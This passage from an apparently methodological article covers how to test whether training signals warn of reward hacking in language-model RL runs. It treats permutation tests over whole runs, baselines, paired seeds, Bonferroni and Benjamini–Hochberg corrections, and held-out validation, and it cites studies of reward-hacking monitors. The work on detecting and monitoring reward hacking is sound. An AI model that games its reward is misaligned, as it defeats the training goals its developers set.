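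This comparison favours the timer, because anyone who has seen the onsets can pick a step that precedes them all. A fair test could set the timer for each run using only the other nine, for example 20 steps before their earliest onset. That gives step 104 for run 7, which has the earliest onset, and step 102 for the rest. The timer still goes off before the onset in all ten runs, although its lead in run 7 is only 18 steps. But it goes off in every run, so a team can't use it to predict which runs will hack.

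The timer is harder to beat when onset varies less, and the onsets here have a standard deviation of only 22.5 steps. For a recipe with a typical onset at step 150 and a standard deviation of 60, a timer would have to go off at about step 73 to precede 90 percent of onsets, typically 77 steps early. A team that stopped training at each alarm would lose about half of the useful steps, so a good signal could help much more. A timer also requires earlier runs of the same recipe, or a forecast like the one Deng and colleagues make before training starts.

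### Pairing each alarm with another run's onset

A signal that responds to events in its own run should fit that run's onset better than it fits the onsets of other runs. A permutation test checks this:

1. Calculate a statistic from the real pairs of alarm and onset.
2. Shuffle the onsets among the runs and calculate it again, many times.
3. Find the share of pairings, including the real one, that do at least as well as the real one. This is the p-value.

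Of the 100 possible pairings of the ten alarms with the ten onsets, 88 put the alarm first. Seven of the alarms sounded by step 120, before any onset. The observed 90 percent is about what chance pairing would give. Randomly shuffling the pairs produces nine or more successes two times out of three and ten out of ten one time in six, so with these alarm and onset steps, even a perfect record would not have been significant.

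The share of runs in which the alarm leads the onset is a weak statistic for this test, and the mean lead is useless. Shuffling changes neither the average alarm step nor the average onset step, so every pairing has a mean lead of 41.0 steps. The correlation between alarm step and onset step works better, because it is high when runs with late alarms also have late onsets. Here it is 0.20, and random pairings give a correlation at least that high roughly 30 percent of the time. With ten runs, the correlation would have to be about 0.55 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test.

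The data don't rule out a useful signal, since an approximate 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.49 to 0.74. Three runs are too few to pass the test because they allow only six pairings, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/6. Four runs allow 24 pairings, which lowers that minimum to 0.042.

### Why the shuffle has to move whole runs

Correlating the signal with the hack rate inside one run and comparing the result with shuffled steps is a misleading test. Both curves drift upward during training, so they will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Shuffling the steps destroys the drift, which makes the real curves look exceptional by comparison. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) used this shuffle on pairs of independently drifting series to measure how badly it fails. Its valid control shuffled the individual random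 increments, which do not drift.

Harris (2021), in *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries*, describes shuffling whole recordings as a solution for neuroscience, where brain activity and behaviour both drift during a session. The shuffle requires no assumption about the shape of either curve, but it needs several independent recordings, which for a training signal means several independent runs.

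Researchers who predict epileptic seizures use a different shuffle. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* moves each seizure's onset to a random time in the preceding seizure-free period and checks whether the alarms still succeed. This test would be too easy to pass for reward hacking because it ignores the time hacking takes to develop, so an alarm based only on the step count would seem to have skill. An onset placed at random in a 400-step run would follow the invented alarm about 72 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for an onset borrowed from another run.

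The seizure study's scoring rule is more useful. It counts an alarm as correct only if the seizure starts within a set period afterward, so very early alarms don't automatically succeed. If hacking had to start 20 to 60 steps after the alarm, the invented signal and the timer at step 100 would each succeed in five of ten hacking runs.

### What the permutation test assumes and what it misses

The test assumes that the runs are interchangeable. As *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) points out, a shuffle of this kind tests both for independence and for whether the trials all come from the same distribution. Suppose a team pools runs from two recipes, and everything happens sooner in one because it has a higher learning rate. Early alarms will then go with early onsets, and the test can give a small p-value even if the signal is unrelated to onset within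 either recipe. Shuffling only among runs of the same recipe solves this problem.

A signal can also have a real but uninteresting connection to the hack rate through a third measurement, such as the length of the model's answers, which a team could monitor with no extra effort. To extend the test to this case, Harris takes each pair of runs and removes from the first run's hack rate whatever a linear formula could predict from the answer lengths in both runs. Harris then checks whether the remainder fits the first run's own signal better than the other run's. Removing only what the first run's answer length predicts would bias the comparison, and in Harris's simulation it produced a significant negative correlation where none existed. The step count does not need this treatment because it is the same in every run and affects the real and borrowed pairs equally.

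The permutation test uses only timing within hacking runs, so it can miss a very useful signal. If an alarm sounded at exactly step 100 in every run that later hacked and never sounded in any other run, every pairing would give the same result and the p-value would be 1.

Detecting that kind of value requires comparing hacking runs with non-hacking runs. In the invented data, two of the twelve runs did not hack, and the alarm stayed silent in only one run, which was one of those two. A run picked at random would also have been a non-hacking run with probability 2/12, or 17 percent. If the alarm had stayed silent in both non-hacking runs and no others, the probability of that match occurring by chance would have been 1 in 66. A few more non-hacking runs would therefore provide more information about this signal than many more hacking runs.

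### Earthquakes and the choice of baseline

A signal can pass the permutation test and still add nothing to what a team already knows. *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) demonstrates this with a deliberately crude rule that, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predicts another at least as large within 50 kilometres and 21 days. The rule predicted about 5 percent of the world's earthquakes from 2000 to 2004. It did worse when Luen and Stark shuffled the times of the earthquakes, with a p-value below 0.001.

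The rule works because earthquakes come in clusters, as was already known, and shuffling removes the clusters. Luen and Stark conclude that researchers should compare a prediction method with a simple rule instead of with chance. They give the example of a weather forecaster, who should at least do better than predicting that tomorrow will be like today.

For reward hacking, the matching rule sounds an alarm when the hack rate reaches 5 percent. This alarm would almost certainly pass a permutation test. A hack rate that grows by 10 percent per step takes about 24 steps to rise from 5 to 50 percent, and one that grows by 3 percent per step takes about 78. A team that can detect hacks needs no other signal to get this warning, so a proposed signal is worth adding only if it gives more warning time or fewer false alarms. Beigi and colleagues were right to compare their signal with the current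 hack rate, although they counted checkpoints.

To compare prediction methods fairly, Luen and Stark adjust each one until its alarms cover the same share of time and space, then see which predicts more earthquakes. A team can compare training signals similarly by setting thresholds so that every signal has the same false alarm rate.

### Comparing two signals on the same runs

Papers often claim that one signal beats another. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that a mismatch between the training software and the software that generates text is often the "earliest" sign of a coming collapse. It compares this mismatch with token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next word, and with the size of the gradients used to update the weights. Which signal comes first depends partly on the thresholds, since lowering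 a signal's threshold makes it trigger sooner.

Two signals from the same runs should be compared by their difference within each run. Call the invented signal A, and suppose that signal B has alarms at steps 84, 95, 70, 128, 90, 117, 80, 101, 88 and 122 in runs 1 to 10. B's alarm comes before A's in every run, by 5 to 22 steps. The mean difference is 12.6 steps, with a 95 percent t-interval of 8.5 to 16.7. Treating the two sets of alarms as separate samples would widen the interval to −8 to 33, because most of the variation comes from differences between runs that affect both signals.

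The onset step cancels out of these differences, so disagreement about how to define onset does not affect them. For the same reason, an earlier alarm may be no better at predicting hacking. For example, the timer at step 100 went off about 10 steps earlier than signal A on average.

The share led needs a different calculation because only runs where the two signals have different outcomes can show which is better. B comes first in all ten runs and A in nine, so they differ only in run 6, which leaves a sample size of one. A two-sided sign test would need at least six runs with different outcomes, all favouring the same signal, to reach the 5 percent level.

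| Runs, all with the same sign | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

### Sharing seeds between two recipes

Two recipes need separate runs, but those runs can use the same seeds. A team that wants to know whether a new reward delays hacking could train both recipes with seeds 1 to 10 and take the difference for each seed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends this pairing, while Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired. Which is better depends on how similarly the two recipes respond to the same seed.

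If the recipes have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and their results have correlation ρ across seeds, the variance of the mean difference over n seeds is

(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)/n.

With separate seeds, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. Sharing seeds therefore reduces the noise if ρ is positive and adds noise if it is negative. When the spreads are equal and ρ is 0.9, each paired run gives as much precision as ten unpaired runs.

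Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 over 22 seeds in a simulated economy where a government learned to set taxes, with or without a universal basic income. In one setting, the paired interval for the effect on wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few broad policies the government settles on, and that the basic income only adjusts that policy.

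Language models may benefit less from shared seeds. Two recipes with the same seed can train on the same problems in the same order, so they share that part of the luck. But once their weights differ slightly, the same random number can select different words, and a rare exploit may appear in one run but not the other. A simple check is to train one recipe twice with the same seed. If onset differs as much between these repeats as between seeds, sharing seeds with another recipe will not help. The stock-trading agent described earlier would probably fail this check, because its results varied widely even with a fixed seed.

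Pairing can also widen the confidence interval when there are few seeds. Sharma's claim that nothing is lost when the correlation is zero holds for the variance but not for the interval. Three pairs give three differences, so the t-interval uses a multiplier of 4.30, compared with 2.78 for two separate groups of three. With equal spreads, the correlation has to exceed about 0.58 before pairing typically narrows the interval. With ten pairs, the threshold falls to about 0.14.

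### What three paired seeds can support

In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. They compared their new method with an established one, DAPO, using the same three seeds for each.

| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method (%) | 87.88 | 87.88 | 87.29 |
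| DAPO (%) | 84.64 | 84.18 | 84.79 |
| Gain (points) | 3.24 | 3.70 | 2.50 |

The mean gain is 3.15 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.64 to 4.65 and p = 0.012. The team correctly counts each pair of runs as one observation, even though each score comes from 14 benchmarks.

That p-value assumes that the gains are normally distributed. The two-sided sign test doesn't need this assumption. It uses only the fact that all three gains are positive, and gives p = 0.25. Three gains are too few to check the assumption, because so small a sample could easily miss occasional bad runs.

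Pairing happened to widen this interval because the two methods' scores are negatively correlated across the three seeds (r = −0.69). An unpaired interval would be about 2.4 to 3.9. Three pairs of unrelated scores would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about half the time, so this one is not evidence that seeds affect the two methods in opposite ways. It also doesn't justify switching to the unpaired interval afterward, because choosing the narrower of two intervals makes the stated confidence level too high.

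Seed 42 also produced the paper's main result. If the team adjusted the method while watching that seed, only the other two seeds are independent tests. Their average gain is 3.10 points, so the improvement does not seem specific to seed 42. With only two gains, however, the t-interval is −4.5 to 10.7, which includes zero.

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) were more cautious with similar data in *The Illusion of Diversity*. Their method for training mathematical reasoning gained 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points over a standard one with three shared seeds. The same t-test would give p = 0.002, but they conclude that three seeds support repeatability "without strong seed-level significance claims". Their conclusion is the better description of both results. The gains are large compared with the spread between the observed runs, so they are probably real, but their exact p-values deserve little weight.

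### Choosing among many signals

The tests so far assume that the signal was chosen in advance, but most teams record dozens of measurements and notice afterward which ones moved before the hacking. Verma, for example, lists five that are said to give 30 to 100 steps of warning before training visibly fails: entropy, the spread of rewards, the distance from the starting model, the size of the gradient, and the rate of badly formatted answers. If 20 useless, independent signals each have a 5 percent chance of passing a test, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95^20).

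The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With 20 signals, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5 percent even if the signals are related. The invented signal, with p = 0.011, would fail. To pass with a sign test, a signal would need at least nine runs and would have to succeed in all of them.

False discovery rate control is less strict. It allows some false positives but limits their average share among the accepted signals. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/20. It finds the highest rank that meets its limit and accepts every signal up to that rank. Suppose the five smallest p-values are these, and the other 15 are above 0.05:

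| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni accepts one signal and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. Benjamini–Hochberg is looser and suits a team deciding which signals to study further, while Bonferroni suits a team about to rely on a signal. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but signals from the same runs can be related in other ways.

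Neither method can compensate for a very small sample. With five runs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value in a sign test is 0.031, so no signal could pass Bonferroni, and Benjamini–Hochberg would accept signals only if at least 13 of the 20 succeeded in all five runs.

*IR³* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method to find internal features that are unusually active in examples of reward hacking. It compares each feature's score on the hacked examples with its scores on about 1,000 random sets of examples. The p-value is the share of random sets that score at least as high, so it can be exactly zero and pass any significance threshold. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* avoids this by adding one to both the number of such sets and the total. Because the test in *IR³* resamples only examples, a significant feature stands out in the hacked examples but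 may not reappear in a model trained with a new seed.

### Tuning on some runs and testing on others

Corrections work only if the team knows how many things it tried. A search usually includes several thresholds, smoothing windows and definitions of onset, and few people keep count. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warn in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that "double dipping", or selecting something and then analysing it with the same data, distorts the results.

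If researchers choose the signal and threshold on pilot runs and report results only on separate, held-out runs, the final test needs no correction for the number of signals and thresholds they tried.

Holding out runs to test the chosen signal leaves a smaller sample. Suppose a team has ten hacking runs and 20 unrelated signals, one of which comes first 95 percent of the time and the others half the time. Testing all 20 on all ten runs with a Bonferroni correction would accept the good signal 60 percent of the time. Choosing the best signal on five runs and requiring a perfect record on the other five would accept it a little under half the time. Bonferroni is therefore somewhat better if the team fixed the list of candidates in advance. If the team also adjusted thresholds along the way, the held-out result is more trustworthy.

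*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents whose training collapsed when they earned rewards for making predictions. Low entropy alone did not reliably indicate collapse, because entropy also fell in several healthy runs, once just before performance jumped from 28 to 59 percent. The final rule therefore also required nearly perfect predictions and nearly maximal length. The team set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then froze them. The rule detected all three of the other collapses, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy settings.

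The exact intervals are still wide, at 29 to 100 percent for detection and 0.2 to 41 percent for false alarms. The false alarm count is also not fully independent of the design, since dips in healthy runs were part of the reason for adding the extra conditions. The detection count is less affected by this problem, but it rests on only three cases.

A detector can depend on the seeds of the runs used to build it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that a detector built from three runs behaved differently on new seeds than on repeats of those runs.

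If a team cannot produce a separate set of runs for testing, it can leave out one run at a time, repeat the whole selection on the rest, and test the resulting rule on the run it left out. The timer example used this method for its step. The repeated selection has to include everything the team adjusted, and the ten results are not fully independent because the ten versions of the rule share most of their data. Once a team uses held-out runs to improve the rule, those runs no longer provide an independent test, so if a signal fails on them and the team changes its threshold, the new threshold has to be tested on new seeds.
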